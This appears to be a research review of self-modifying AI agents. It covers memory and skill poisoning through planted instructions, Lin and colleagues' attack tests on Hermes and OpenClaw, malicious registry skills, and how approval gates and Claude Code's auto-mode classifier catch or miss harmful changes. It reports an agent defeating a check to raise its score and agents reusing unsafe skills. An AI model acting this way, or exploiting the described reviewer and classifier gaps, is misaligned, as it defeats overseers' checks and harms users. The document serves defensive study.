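A test of 200 tasks has only an 18% chance of including a danger that arises once in 1,000 tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested its most promising agents on 200 SWE-bench tasks and the rest on fewer. Testers would need about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance, unless they deliberately included dangerous cases.

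Running time can affect results even when it isn't part of the score. The Darwin Gödel Machine imposed a strict time limit on each run, so a slow check could in principle turn a success into a failure.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* that a change's success is evidence that it is useful, but not that it is safe to use more widely. If the selection process ignores relevant constraints, it can keep changes that are unsafe in other settings. They present this as a possible mechanism and don't claim that usefulness and safety must conflict.

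The argument is plausible, but none of the experiments above shows an agent dropping a safety step because it took time, and AFlow became less safe by adding a step. The evidence is better for the other two mechanisms, since agents in the memory tests applied past lessons where they caused harm, and an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score by defeating a check. It's less certain that leaving safety out of the measure caused the wider declines in the table, because Shao and colleagues did not repeat the searches with safety included in the score.

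### Do these agents have unusual access?

Irregular's agent could train and deploy a model. An agent that runs on a rented model normally can't do either, so it couldn't repeat what happened in the experiment. Fine-tuning may also have looked unusually attractive because the model had no prior knowledge of the Kelp language.

But each of the agent's rights is normal in software work. Engineers who maintain a self-hosted model need to train it to improve it, and they need to deploy the result so that people can use it. An agent that takes over their work may receive both rights without anyone considering what they allow together. Irregular points out in its own account that training and deployment can each be legitimate while their combination produces a lasting change that nobody separately authorised. Companies deal with a similar problem in accounting, where they often prevent the person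 who adds a new supplier from also approving payments to it.

Researchers are also giving agents this kind of access more often. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), an agent edited 64,512 of a model's 32.7 billion weights to stop the model from getting stuck reading files. The model's success rate on a security benchmark rose by 14.2 percentage points. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that works inside a training run and can change the data, the objective and the network's design. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model edits its own weights.

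The purpose of these projects, however, was to change the model. They show that such access is no longer unusual in research, but not how many businesses grant it or how often an agent would use it without being asked. *Reinforcement Building* also found that improving the harness helped more than updating the weights on the same data. A company might therefore lose little by steering its agents towards harness changes, which are easier to inspect and undo.

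The objection is weaker against the memory experiments, because those agents needed only a record of earlier work, not access to weights or training software. A customer-service agent that keeps notes, sees its ratings and can issue refunds would have everything it needs to learn the wrong lesson.

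## How can one bad input become a lasting change?

In Shao and colleagues' refund simulation, the agent drew a bad lesson from genuine ratings. An outsider can also plant a bad lesson. For example, a dishonest supplier might add an instruction to an invoice for any automated reader to pay into a different account. This instruction does lasting damage only if a bookkeeping agent saves it.

### How a document turns into a rule

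The change can happen in small steps that each look reasonable. The agent reads the invoice and saves a note in memory that the supplier's account has changed. In a new session a month later, the agent reads the note, which no longer mentions the invoice, and takes it for something the user decided. After a few payments go through, the agent writes a skill for paying this supplier that includes the account number.

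*MemHarmBench* (2026) describes the same problem, in which an agent may keep an outside instruction as a rule or preference and apply it after the original text is gone. Chen and colleagues suggest following a piece of information through each of these steps and checking what it can influence at each one. They distinguish permission to store information from "activation authority", the right of stored information to affect a later decision. The bookkeeping agent has to store the invoice, but it shouldn't let the invoice determine where the money goes. A harness can't easily enforce this distinction, because stored information reaches the model as text whether or not it has that authority.

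Some attackers change an agent's files directly. *Bad Memory* (2026) recounts a Cisco demonstration in which a malicious software package edited memory files that Claude Code loads in every project, and the change survived restarts. An agent that learns from experience writes such files itself, so an attacker only has to influence what it reads. *SkillPoison* (2026) studies attacks of this kind, in which the agent's normal process for turning experience into skills produces harmful guidance without anyone tampering with the skill file.

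The central mistake is to trust a skill because the agent wrote it, even though part of its content may have come from an outsider. Lin and colleagues found this assumption in Hermes, which scanned skills from outside but, by default, not those its own agent wrote. Hermes has a background review, a separate run of the model that rereads a conversation and saves useful procedures. In one of their scenarios, a retrieved document contained a hidden instruction, and the review turned it into a skill that looked like an ordinary check of login credentials but also sent them to an outside address.

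It is safer to trust a skill no more than the least trustworthy text the agent read before writing it. But under this rule, nearly all of the bookkeeping agent's skills would be suspect, including the useful fix for the swapped columns, because the agent reads documents from banks and suppliers all day.

Agents that share what they learn can also pass on an infection. Lin and colleagues cite ClawWorm, an experimental attack that spread from one agent to another in 64.5% of 1,800 trials.

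### The test on Hermes and OpenClaw

Lin and colleagues compared Hermes with OpenClaw, another popular open-source assistant that people run on their own machines. They wrote 40 attack scenarios, ten in each of four categories:

- integrity, such as corrupting the agent's goals or skills
- confidentiality, such as leaking credentials or system prompts
- availability, such as exhausting storage or running up costs
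- privacy, such as building a profile of the user

The tests used GPT-5 as the model in both products and repeated each scenario three times. In Hermes, every scenario went through both the background review and the process for installing a skill from a registry, where a scanner checks the skill.

| Route | Check on the route | Stopped | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes, background review | None | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
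| Hermes, installation from a registry | Scanner | 1 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| OpenClaw | Approval queue | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

The scanner blocked only one scenario, in which several skills combined to take an unauthorised action. It flagged three others in one run out of three, but those attacks still succeeded. The paper's abstract reports this 2.5% block rate for the self-learning route, where the scanner never ran, but the body reports it for the installation route.

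The experiment is good evidence that Hermes's background review had no effective barrier in the version tested (v0.15.1). It is weaker evidence of how well the scanner could work on that route, because Lin and colleagues left it off there, as Hermes does by default. Forty hand-written scenarios also can't give a precise block rate for attacks in general. Even if they were a random sample, one block in 40 would be compatible with a true block rate as high as 13%.

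### Did the approval gate make the difference?

OpenClaw's perfect score counts proposals that were still waiting for consent. Nobody in the experiment had to accept or reject them, and an owner who approved everything would have let all 40 through. But the harness did keep every proposal out of the live skills without having to recognise any of them as an attack, which is an advantage over a scanner.

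However, the comparison doesn't show the effect of the gate alone, because Lin and colleagues sent the OpenClaw scenarios through its installation route, not through a background review like the one in Hermes. The June 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*, the manual page on agent-written skills, also lists automatic proposals from conversations as off by default. With that default, OpenClaw probably would not have drafted a skill from a poisoned conversation unless the user asked for one.

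The products also differed in other ways. Hermes gave its reviewer the raw conversation, while the OpenClaw memory plugin in the study removed sensitive details and saved only memories that passed a score threshold. A cleaner experiment would run the same scenarios in Hermes with its optional approval setting on and then off.

Lin and colleagues also report that Hermes activates 3.5 times as much "attack surface" as OpenClaw. They divide a self-changing agent into five parts and its cycle of change into five stages, then count how many of the 25 combinations each product's learning features open to attack. The factor of 3.5 comes from a count near the end of the paper, which gives seven for Hermes and two for OpenClaw. But their detailed mapping, which names each combination, gives four for Hermes and two for OpenClaw, so a factor of two has better support. Neither figure measures how likely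 or serious an attack would be.

#### Were the saved skills programs or text?

Hermes and OpenClaw most likely both stored skills as text with optional code. The paper draws too sharp a contrast when it describes Hermes's skills as executable Python files and OpenClaw's saved memories as data that can't run. The Hermes manual as it stood on 22 June 2026, close to the version tested, shows a skill that Nous Research labels as agent-created, made up of a SKILL.md file and a folder of reference documents. Other skills in the same listing have a folder for scripts. One of the paper's examples of a generated skill searches the Hermes folder for SKILL.md files. OpenClaw's skills in June were also SKILL.md files that could come with scripts.

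A text skill can still do harm. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) distinguishes malicious scripts from malicious directions in the text, which an agent may carry out with its own tools and permissions. A script does the same thing every time it runs, but a model might ignore or refuse written directions.

#### Does a saved instruction cause harm?

In the results table, an attack counts as successful if its content was still there afterwards. It can cause harm only if a later session also loads the skill, follows it, and has the permissions to carry it out. But in most of the SkillsBench runs with Codex and Gemini CLI that Li and colleagues examined, the agent never opened the skills it had written.

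Other evidence suggests that Hermes does reuse what it saves. In *MerchantBench* (2026), where agents run a simulated online shop, Hermes wrote a skill for the shop in 17 of 24 runs, with no attacker involved. It later used 17 of the 18 skills it created.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes one case in which skills saved by Hermes led to harm. The agent doing the work never asked to save anything, but the background review wrote skills anyway. Of the six files Hermes wrote, five were unsafe. In a new session, Hermes received three harmless tasks. It opened unsafe skills and did harm in all three, but it still produced useful work, so a user who checked only the results might have noticed nothing. In one task, it read the saved skills and then wrote a logging script that sent out information about its environment. This single illustrative case doesn't show how often a saved instruction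 leads to harm.

Even a low rate of harm could matter, because a saved instruction can cause harm in every session. If a bad skill causes harm in 2% of sessions, and the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one harmful session in 50 is about 64%.

Some of the 40 scenarios don't need an attacker. In one, a user confides that work is stressful and they are having trouble sleeping, and the background review turns this into a skill that looks for signs of the user's emotional state. In another, the user asks for a skill that improves all the other skills, and the resulting skill keeps creating more. These failures are closer to the overbroad lessons in Shao and colleagues' experiments than to prompt injection, so 40 out of 40 is not a success rate for prompt injection alone.

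#### OpenClaw has since changed its default

The gate that Lin and colleagues tested no longer protects new OpenClaw installations by default. OpenClaw's August 2026 release, *v2026.8.1*, made self-learning automatic for new installations and removed some approval prompts, according to its release notes. Existing users kept their earlier choice.

In September, OpenClaw's *Self-learning* argued that the automatic mode was a safe default, partly because the review could edit files only in its own skills folder and gained no extra permissions. Those limits restrict the review, but a skill it writes can later load in a session with access to email or payments. At the time, OpenClaw also didn't scan automatic edits for security problems afterwards or automatically save a copy of the earlier version.

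By late November, OpenClaw had added a scanner that refuses a change after a critical finding and a saved version that the owner can restore, both described on its current *Skill Workshop* page. The June experiment tested neither, so its result for OpenClaw doesn't show how the present default would perform.

### Skills from public registries

An agent can also get a bad skill from a public registry, where people publish skills for others to install. Several registries offer tens of thousands. *SkillHarm* (2026) points out that agents often treat a web page as untrusted but expect to follow an installed skill's instructions. A malicious author who gets a skill installed therefore doesn't need to trick the agent into saving anything.

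In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported at least one vulnerability in 8,126 of 31,132 skills, or 26.1%. They had collected 42,447 skills from two registries in December 2025, then removed duplicates, very short files, skills in other languages and skills whose source had disappeared.

Their definition of a vulnerability is much broader than malware. It covers code written to do harm, careless code that an attacker could exploit, and patterns that could lead to harm even if nobody intended it. They looked for 14 patterns and gave each a fixed severity:

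| Severity | Examples | What Liu and colleagues take it to suggest |
|---|---|---|
| High | Hidden instructions, collection of credentials, disguised code | Malice or an immediate risk |
| Medium | Data sent to a fixed outside address, unexplained use of administrator rights | Carelessness or an attack |
| Low | Excessive permissions, dependencies without a fixed version | Poor security habits |

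About 5.2% of the skills had a high-severity pattern, such as downloading a script from the internet and running it. Some of these skills may be the work of careless authors rather than malicious ones, because the program assigned severity by pattern and couldn't determine what the author intended.

The survey used automatic scanners to pick out candidates and an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge them. To check the method, two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand. In that sample, 86.7% of the skills the method flagged were vulnerable by the survey's definition, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable ones. Liu and colleagues put the true rate between 23% and 30%. Leaving out security testing tools, which often look dangerous because of their purpose, lowers the estimate to 24.8%. But the 7,353 skills whose source had disappeared may have included more malicious ones than the rest.

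The odds of a vulnerability were 2.12 times as high for skills with scripts as for text-only skills. If that ratio is unadjusted, the survey's totals imply that about 40% of skills with scripts and 24% of text-only skills had a vulnerability. Banning scripts would therefore leave many of the flagged skills in place.

The survey is now a year old, and it covered an early period, about two months after skills appeared in Claude Code. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) collected 98,380 skills from the same two registries a month later. The number of skills has also grown quickly on ClawHub, a registry for OpenClaw skills. ClawHub's listings carry results from three scanners, but *After the Party* (2026) raises the concern that a registry that doubles within months can outgrow its safeguards.

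*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) applies a stricter method to all of ClawHub. It separates skills that a detector flags from those that two of the researchers confirm by hand, then tests whether an attack on flagged cases works in a sandbox or with a live agent. The 26.1% in the earlier survey refers to skills flagged by a detector, so it shouldn't be read as the share of skills that would harm a user.

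A skill can also pass every check and still bring in bad material later. *Technical Report* (2026) finds that 17.7% of ClawHub skills fetch untrusted third-party content, such as web pages or social media posts. An attacker can put instructions in that content without changing the skill. If the agent learns from its sessions, those instructions could end up in a new skill that no registry has scanned.

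### Can the owner undo a bad change?

Deleting the source of a bad input may not undo the changes it caused. *Bad Memory* recounts a report by the security company Snyk on malicious ClawHub skills that altered files agents load in later sessions, including their memory. An owner who uninstalled such a skill would still have the altered memory. *SkillHarm* also tests skills that look harmless on the first run but change their own saved content, so the harm appears only in a later task. A check at installation would miss that change.

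Chen and colleagues stress that blocking a harmful action doesn't repair its cause. If the bookkeeping company stopped one payment to the false account, the account number could remain in a memory, in the payment skill, and in any other skill the agent had based on them. OpenClaw merges skills that cover the same task, which keeps the collection small but makes it more likely that a new skill will inherit an error like this.

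Saved versions help if someone notices the problem soon enough. OpenClaw now keeps the ten newest versions of each skill. In *MerchantBench*, two models reached 20 patches in a single run on Hermes. At that pace, OpenClaw could delete the last clean version before anyone found the problem. OpenClaw also archives skills that nobody has used for 30 days, but the payment skill would stay because it would run every month.

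To clean up properly, the bookkeeping company would need a record of what the agent had read before it wrote each file. The company could then find every memory and skill the agent wrote after reading the dishonest invoice, and check those first.

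## Which changes may an agent make freely, and which need approval?

A company has less to clean up if its harness stops a bad change before it takes effect. But a harness that stopped every change would also stop the agent from learning, so most products allow some changes and hold others back. The products differ in which changes they allow, and several revised their rules during 2026.

### How five products treat each kind of change

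The table covers Hermes, OpenClaw, Claude Code, NanoClaw and Letta Code. NanoClaw runs each agent in a container, a closed-off environment with its own files and programs. Letta Code, a harness from Letta, lets an agent rewrite parts of the harness itself. "Needs approval" means a person or a separate program must accept the change first. The entries for Claude Code describe auto mode, its usual default, in which a second model called the classifier reviews riskier actions in place of the user.

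| Change | Free | Needs approval | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | NanoClaw; Claude Code | Hermes, with its memory approval setting on | – |
| Instructions | NanoClaw; the CLAUDE.md in a project's main folder in Claude Code | Instruction files in Claude Code's own folder | The CLAUDE.md that NanoClaw assembles |
| Skills | Hermes and new installations of OpenClaw, by default | Claude Code; Hermes, with its skill approval setting on | OpenClaw, after a critical scanner finding |
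| Packages and tools | NanoClaw, for packages that last one session | NanoClaw, for lasting packages and tool servers; Claude Code, for the file that lists a project's tool servers | NanoClaw, for replacing a plugin's tool server |
| Permission settings | Letta Code | Claude Code | NanoClaw, for container settings; Claude Code, with an optional write block on |

The products mostly agree at the two ends, where memory is free and permission settings are not. They differ most over skills and instructions.

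### A request to NanoClaw, from proposal to restart

A NanoClaw agent can edit its memory folder and a file of standing instructions without approval. It can't edit the container's settings, the code that runs the agent, or the CLAUDE.md file that NanoClaw rebuilds each time the container starts. NanoClaw makes these read-only in the container's file system, so scripts the agent writes can't change them either.

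The agent can also make two kinds of request that it can't carry out alone. It can ask for new software packages or for a new tool server (a program that offers tools over MCP). Suppose the bookkeeping agent starts receiving scanned statements and wants tesseract-ocr, a program that reads text from images. The request goes through these steps:

1. The agent submits the package name and a reason. It can ask for up to 20 packages at once, but the names can't include version numbers, options or special shell characters.
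2. Software in the container checks the names. The host machine checks them again, because they will become part of a shell command.
3. NanoClaw sends a card showing the agent, the packages and the reason to an administrator of that agent's group. If it can't reach one, it tries the global administrators and then the owners. If there is nobody eligible, the request fails at once.
4. The administrator approves or rejects the request. A rejection can include a one-line reason, which NanoClaw passes on to the agent.
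5. After an approval, the host adds the package to the container's settings, rebuilds the image from which the container starts, and stops the running container.
6. The agent restarts with a message telling it to check that the package works and report to the user.

Adding a tool server follows the same route but needs only a restart. The agent's request to add the server can't supply credentials, so the agent enters a placeholder, and a separate credential store fills in the real value when the tool sends a request.

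The card shows a package's name but not its code. The agent can't specify a version, so the administrator doesn't choose one either. On installations that start from a security-scanned image, NanoClaw labels the rebuilt image as derived, because the vendor's scan didn't cover the packages the agent added.

The agent can install a package in its workspace for the current session without approval, and NanoClaw recommends this for one-off tasks. The approval requirement therefore keeps new code from becoming a permanent part of the container, but doesn't stop the agent from running it.

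### Two separate checks in Hermes

Hermes has a setting that requires approval for changes to skills, but it is off by default. When on, it covers every kind of change, including deleting a skill or editing its supporting files. It applies both to changes the agent makes during a task and to those from the background review.

Nous Research explains that a skill file is too long to approve in the middle of a conversation, so the owner reviews changes separately. One command lists the waiting changes with a short summary of each, and another shows which lines would change. Hermes truncates the line-by-line view in chat apps, so someone reviewing on a phone may not see the whole change. The owner can also approve all the waiting changes with a single command.

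The content scanner looks for dangerous patterns in the skills that the agent writes, while the approval setting holds every change for approval, regardless of its content. An owner can turn on either, both or neither. With only the scanner on, a rule such as "every bank swaps its columns" would probably take effect immediately, because nothing in it looks dangerous. With only the approval setting on, the owner has to spot malicious code without the scanner's help.

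Memory has its own approval setting. If an owner turns on approval only for skills, the dishonest supplier could still get the agent to save the false account number as a memory.

### Protected files in Claude Code

Claude Code keeps a project's skills, subagents and settings in a folder called `.claude`. Anthropic protects this folder and some other files that affect how Claude or the user's programs run, such as the list of tool servers and the startup files for the command line. An ordinary allow rule can't pre-approve edits to these files, even if it covers everything in `.claude`, because Claude Code checks for protected files before it looks at the allow rules.

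The outcome depends on the permission mode. The table follows the September edition of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

| Mode | Ordinary edits in the project | Writes to protected files |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Claude Code asks the user | Claude Code asks the user |
| Accept edits | Go ahead | Claude Code asks the user |
| Plan | Wait until the user approves a plan | The classifier decides, or the user if auto mode is unavailable |
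| Auto | Go ahead | The classifier decides |
| Don't ask | Need a rule that already allows them | Claude Code denies them |
| Bypass permissions | Go ahead | Go ahead |

Plan mode has an exception. If the user started the session with bypass mode available, protected writes go ahead during planning too.

Memory notes, plans and some temporary files are exempt from this protection. The bookkeeping agent could therefore record the bank's swapped columns in a memory note without review, but it would need approval to save the same fix as a skill.

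A user can also approve more than the change they were asked about. When Claude Code asks permission to write to a project's `.claude` folder, it can offer to allow all edits there for the rest of the session. The folder holds permission settings as well as skills, so a user who accepts the offer to save time on a skill apparently also allows changes to the settings.

Anthropic warns that a user's rule denying edits to a file doesn't stop a script that opens the file directly, and recommends an operating-system sandbox to block such scripts. The protection on NanoClaw's read-only files doesn't depend on the harness recognising what a command will do.

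### How Claude Code's rules changed during 2026

Early in the year, Anthropic's manual exempted the folders for skills, subagents and saved commands from approval because Claude routinely writes there. Users reported that Claude Code asked for approval to change skills anyway. By late September, the only exemption Anthropic listed within `.claude` was for worktrees, which are separate working copies of a project. The current list still omits skills but adds memory notes, plans and scratch files, some of which may have been exempt before Anthropic listed them.

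Claude Code's bypass mode required approval before a write to `.claude` until version 2.1.126 removed that prompt on 1 May, according to the release notes quoted by Matins (2026). In June, Anthropic extended protection in the other modes to more files that can run code, such as settings for build tools. Claude Code now requires approval to edit these files even if the user has chosen to accept edits automatically.

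The default mode probably affected more people than any of these exemptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explained that developers had to turn on auto mode themselves when it launched. In August, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and on 28 September it extended the default to every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code. For users who never change their settings, a classifier now usually decides whether the agent can write a skill.

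From 29 September, some Claude Code runs with no user present started in auto mode. On 16 October, Anthropic returned them to Manual mode, where Claude Code denies any action that would need an answer from a user, unless the developer has arranged for approval in another way.

On 1 October, Anthropic also introduced mods, a more powerful kind of change. A mod is a plugin that can alter how Claude Code itself behaves, for example by adding rules for tool calls. Users can have Claude write one from a description, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code Docs*. At first, Claude Code needed the user's approval before turning on a mod that Claude had written. Since 9 November, it has turned these mods on without approval in auto and bypass modes. Claude saves them in a protected folder, so in auto mode the classifier still reviews the write.

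This matters because some mods can override permission rules. Anthropic states that an installed mod can approve an action that a deny rule forbids, unless the machine has organisation-managed settings or the user signed in through a Team or Enterprise plan. If mods that Claude writes have the same power, an individual user's deny rules depend partly on whether the classifier detects a dangerous mod. Letta more explicitly describes its own mods as fully trusted code that can change permission policies, and recommends them to users who want to alter the harness's limits.

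### What separates free changes from restricted ones?

Many of these rules depend on how long a change lasts. NanoClaw lets an agent install a package for one session but requires approval to build it into every future session. This makes sense even for the same package, because a mistake in a permanent install can affect many more tasks.

Whether a change needs approval should also depend on how much it can affect. A new tool server, unlike a note about the user's preferred tone, lets an agent act on services it couldn't use before. A change can also affect other agents. Hermes can read skills from a folder shared by a team or by several programs, and Nous Research warns that Hermes can also edit those skills if the operating system allows it. The bookkeeping company should therefore restrict changes to a shared skill folder more than changes to the bakery's own folder.

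NanoClaw mostly restricts the changes that are easier to undo and leaves the harder ones unrestricted. The packages and tool servers that an administrator has approved are all in one configuration record, which the administrator can inspect and reverse. The agent can edit its memory and instructions freely, and those edits leave no approval record. The folder that holds the memory and instructions has no version history, so an owner who wants the old text back needs a separate backup.

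The rules are stricter for changes that affect the limits themselves. A project's settings file can't start Claude Code in auto or bypass mode, so an agent can't edit that file to give later sessions a less restrictive mode. By default, the classifier blocks Claude from sending keystrokes to its own window to operate the interface, and from writing to the transcripts of its sessions. The classifier reads those transcripts to find restrictions the user has stated, such as "don't push", so if Claude could edit them, it might remove a restriction.

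Whether a change affects the permission system should usually outweigh the other considerations. A bad skill affects the tasks that load it, but a change to the permission system can remove the checks on every later change. Such a change can also be small and easy to reverse, which would make it look harmless by the other considerations.

### Should an agent be free to edit its standing instructions?

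Changes to standing instructions warrant approval because these instructions load in every session and can affect every task. Yet NanoClaw lets agents change them without approval, and Claude Code seems to do much the same by default. Anthropic's list of protected files doesn't include a CLAUDE.md in a project's main folder, so under the published rules an agent in auto mode can edit that file without the classifier checking the change.

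The best reason to let an agent change its instructions without approval is that instructions don't give it any new permissions. People also adjust their preferences often, so requiring an administrator to approve a change like "use British spelling" would waste time.

But instructions can change how an agent uses the permissions it already has. The bookkeeping agent is allowed to post entries to the ledger. If it copied a line from a dishonest invoice into its instructions, such as "accept this supplier's bills without checking them against an order", it could follow that line in every later session and make the ledger wrong.

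Letting an agent change its own instructions freely can also weaken other approval requirements. A NanoClaw agent could tell itself to install the same unapproved package at the start of each session, which would have much the same effect as installing it permanently. In Claude Code, the classifier reads CLAUDE.md when it reviews an action, so text the agent adds there could influence the review. How serious this is depends on how much weight the classifier gives the file.

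It seems reasonable to let an agent change its own instructions without approval when it can do little harm with its existing permissions. This would cover an agent that only drafts letters for a person to send. An agent that can pay suppliers should need approval, unless the harness enforces a separate check on each payment.

A company could also split the file, keeping rules such as "never post an entry to a closed period" in a read-only part and letting the agent record preferences in an editable part. The harness would still need to enforce the most important rules. Keeping earlier versions of the editable part would be even easier. The owner could see when a bad line was added and remove it, without interrupting the agent each time it learned a preference, though this wouldn't prevent the bad edit.

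### Should free writing be the default?

Supporters of letting agents write freely point to the drawbacks of asking for approval. In its launch announcement for auto mode, Anthropic described conservative defaults as safe but a barrier to long unsupervised tasks. The company has also argued that constant prompts teach developers to click "yes" without reading, as Claude Marketplaces reported in August. Anthropic found that users accept 93% of the manual prompts in Claude Code, which could be because they approve carelessly or because most of the requests are harmless.

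Another argument against requiring approval for skills by default is that an owner who never opens the settings may never open the approval queue either. That owner's agent would keep proposing the fix for the swapped columns and never get to use it. OpenClaw's switch to automatic learning avoids this problem.

Supporters of approval by default worry about the same inattentive owner. Someone who doesn't know that an agent can write its own skills can't decide to restrict it and won't check for bad skills. Lin and colleagues' tests showed that Hermes's defaults can leave such an owner with harmful skills, which an approval queue would have held back.

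The evidence about prompts applies less well to skills. A prompt about a shell command stops the work until someone answers, but Hermes can queue a proposed skill and continue with the task, so waiting for approval mainly delays learning. New skills may also be infrequent, as they were in *MerchantBench*, but some models there edited their skills so often that an owner might just approve every change.

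A classifier avoids the delay and protects people who never look at a queue, if its judgment is good enough. Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety, and it doesn't make it the default everywhere. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, start in Manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise.

The right default therefore depends partly on who would suffer from a mistake. Someone experimenting with Hermes at home can reasonably let it write skills freely, especially with a scanner and saved versions. The bookkeeping company's customers can't see its settings and would bear much of the harm, so the company should choose stricter rules. It could let each agent save notes in its own customer's folder, require approval for skills that other customers' agents will load, and make the permission file read-only.

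## How well do people and programs review an agent's changes?

Requiring approval for shared skills protects the bookkeeping company's customers only if the reviewer notices the bad skills. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, some developers avoided the constant prompts by turning off permission checks. Anthropic built auto mode mainly for these developers and made another model the reviewer.

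### Do people read what they approve?

Anthropic reported that users accepted 97% of permission prompts by August 2026, up from 93%. A high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, but an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides better evidence of it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

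The testers were not risking their own files, so they may have been more careless than real owners. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. But the testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habit is the most likely reason for the drop, although testers who clicked quickly may also have reached 50 prompts more often.

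Reviewing code is closer to reviewing a skill, because the reviewer has a whole change to read. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of agents' code by 400 repeat reviewers. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in each person's earlier reviews to 36.8% in the later ones, and comments fell by 22% between the first tenth of reviews and the last. Approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell over the period, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient. Yu and colleagues think habit explains the pattern best, but they didn't measure code quality directly, and better code would also need fewer comments.

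Most of the bookkeeping company's customers aren't programmers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on every action approved these seven 40.3% of the time. Approval depended on the action, with 88% allowing an unrequested call to the airport but only 21% allowing a public post about their travels.

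Another group in the experiment wrote standing rules. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that the assistant asked about. Overall, this group's blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who decided on everything. The comparison isn't fully randomised, because Yan later recruited extra people for this group alone. Still, it suggests that letting customers write their own rules wouldn't add much protection if most of those rules only produce another prompt.

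User review also depends on what the approval prompt shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run anything in the script.

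People may pay more attention to larger proposals. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual actions, although they may reject a plan because it is unsuitable rather than unsafe. The bookkeeping company would probably do better to show its reviewer a few finished skills, each with a plain description of what would change, than to ask about every edit.

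Agents also shouldn't learn from the reviewer's clicks. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than a preference. Experienced users seem to shift some of their attention from approving to watching. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that they turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Watching the agent offers little protection against a background review that writes skills when the user is away.

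### A second model as the reviewer

Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages, CLAUDE.md and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple reads and searches. When Claude Code itself calls the classifier, it removes the agent's explanations and the results of those tool calls.

A hidden instruction in an invoice can't influence the classifier directly, because the classifier never receives the invoice. The agent can't argue for its action either. But the classifier often can't tell where a detail came from. If the bookkeeping agent writes a new account number into its payment skill, the classifier receives the number but can't tell whether it came from the owner's records or from the dishonest supplier.

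When Anthropic also gave it the tool results and the agent's messages, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but does more than the user authorised. When given only the tool calls, the classifier caught the most dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. The second stage cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it raised the share of overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

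| Test of auto mode | Sample | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, staff's ordinary tool calls | 10,000 | – | 0.4% |
| Same, real overeager actions | 52 | 17% | – |
| Same, invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% | – |
| Anthropic, commands planted in the tester study | 1,053 | 11% | – |
| Independent test on ambiguous tasks, all actions | 253 | 81.0% | – |
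| Same, only actions the classifier reviewed | 160 | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The test included only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A request to "clean up the PR", for instance, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the code's shared history.

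The last two rows come from *Measuring the Permission Gate*, for which Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote tasks that left the permitted scope or risk unclear. The miss rates are much higher than Anthropic's, but the results are consistent because these tasks target the classifier's weakest point. The test also dates from April, before some of Anthropic's improvements.

More than a third of the actions never reached the classifier, because they were edits to files inside the project. Ji and colleagues found that agents made such edits when the expected command wasn't available. This gap matters for agents that change themselves, because they do so mostly by editing files. Claude Code's classifier now reviews writes to the skills folder, but not edits to a project's main CLAUDE.md. None of these tests measured how often the classifier catches a harmful skill, so their rates are only a rough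 guide to how well it would catch one.

Anthropic also reports that, among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

The testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded on average when the latest Claude models ran without auto mode, so the result is mostly due to the models rather than the reviewer. The blogger Willison (2026) welcomed the result but asked for more independent confirmation.

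The classifier checks a subagent's task before it starts, its actions while it runs, and its work when it finishes. If the last check finds a problem, the main agent still receives the subagent's report, but with a warning. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic advises against replacing review with auto mode for sensitive operations. This advice is sensible for owners who read each request, but the tester study suggests that many don't.

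### What can a scanner find in a skill?

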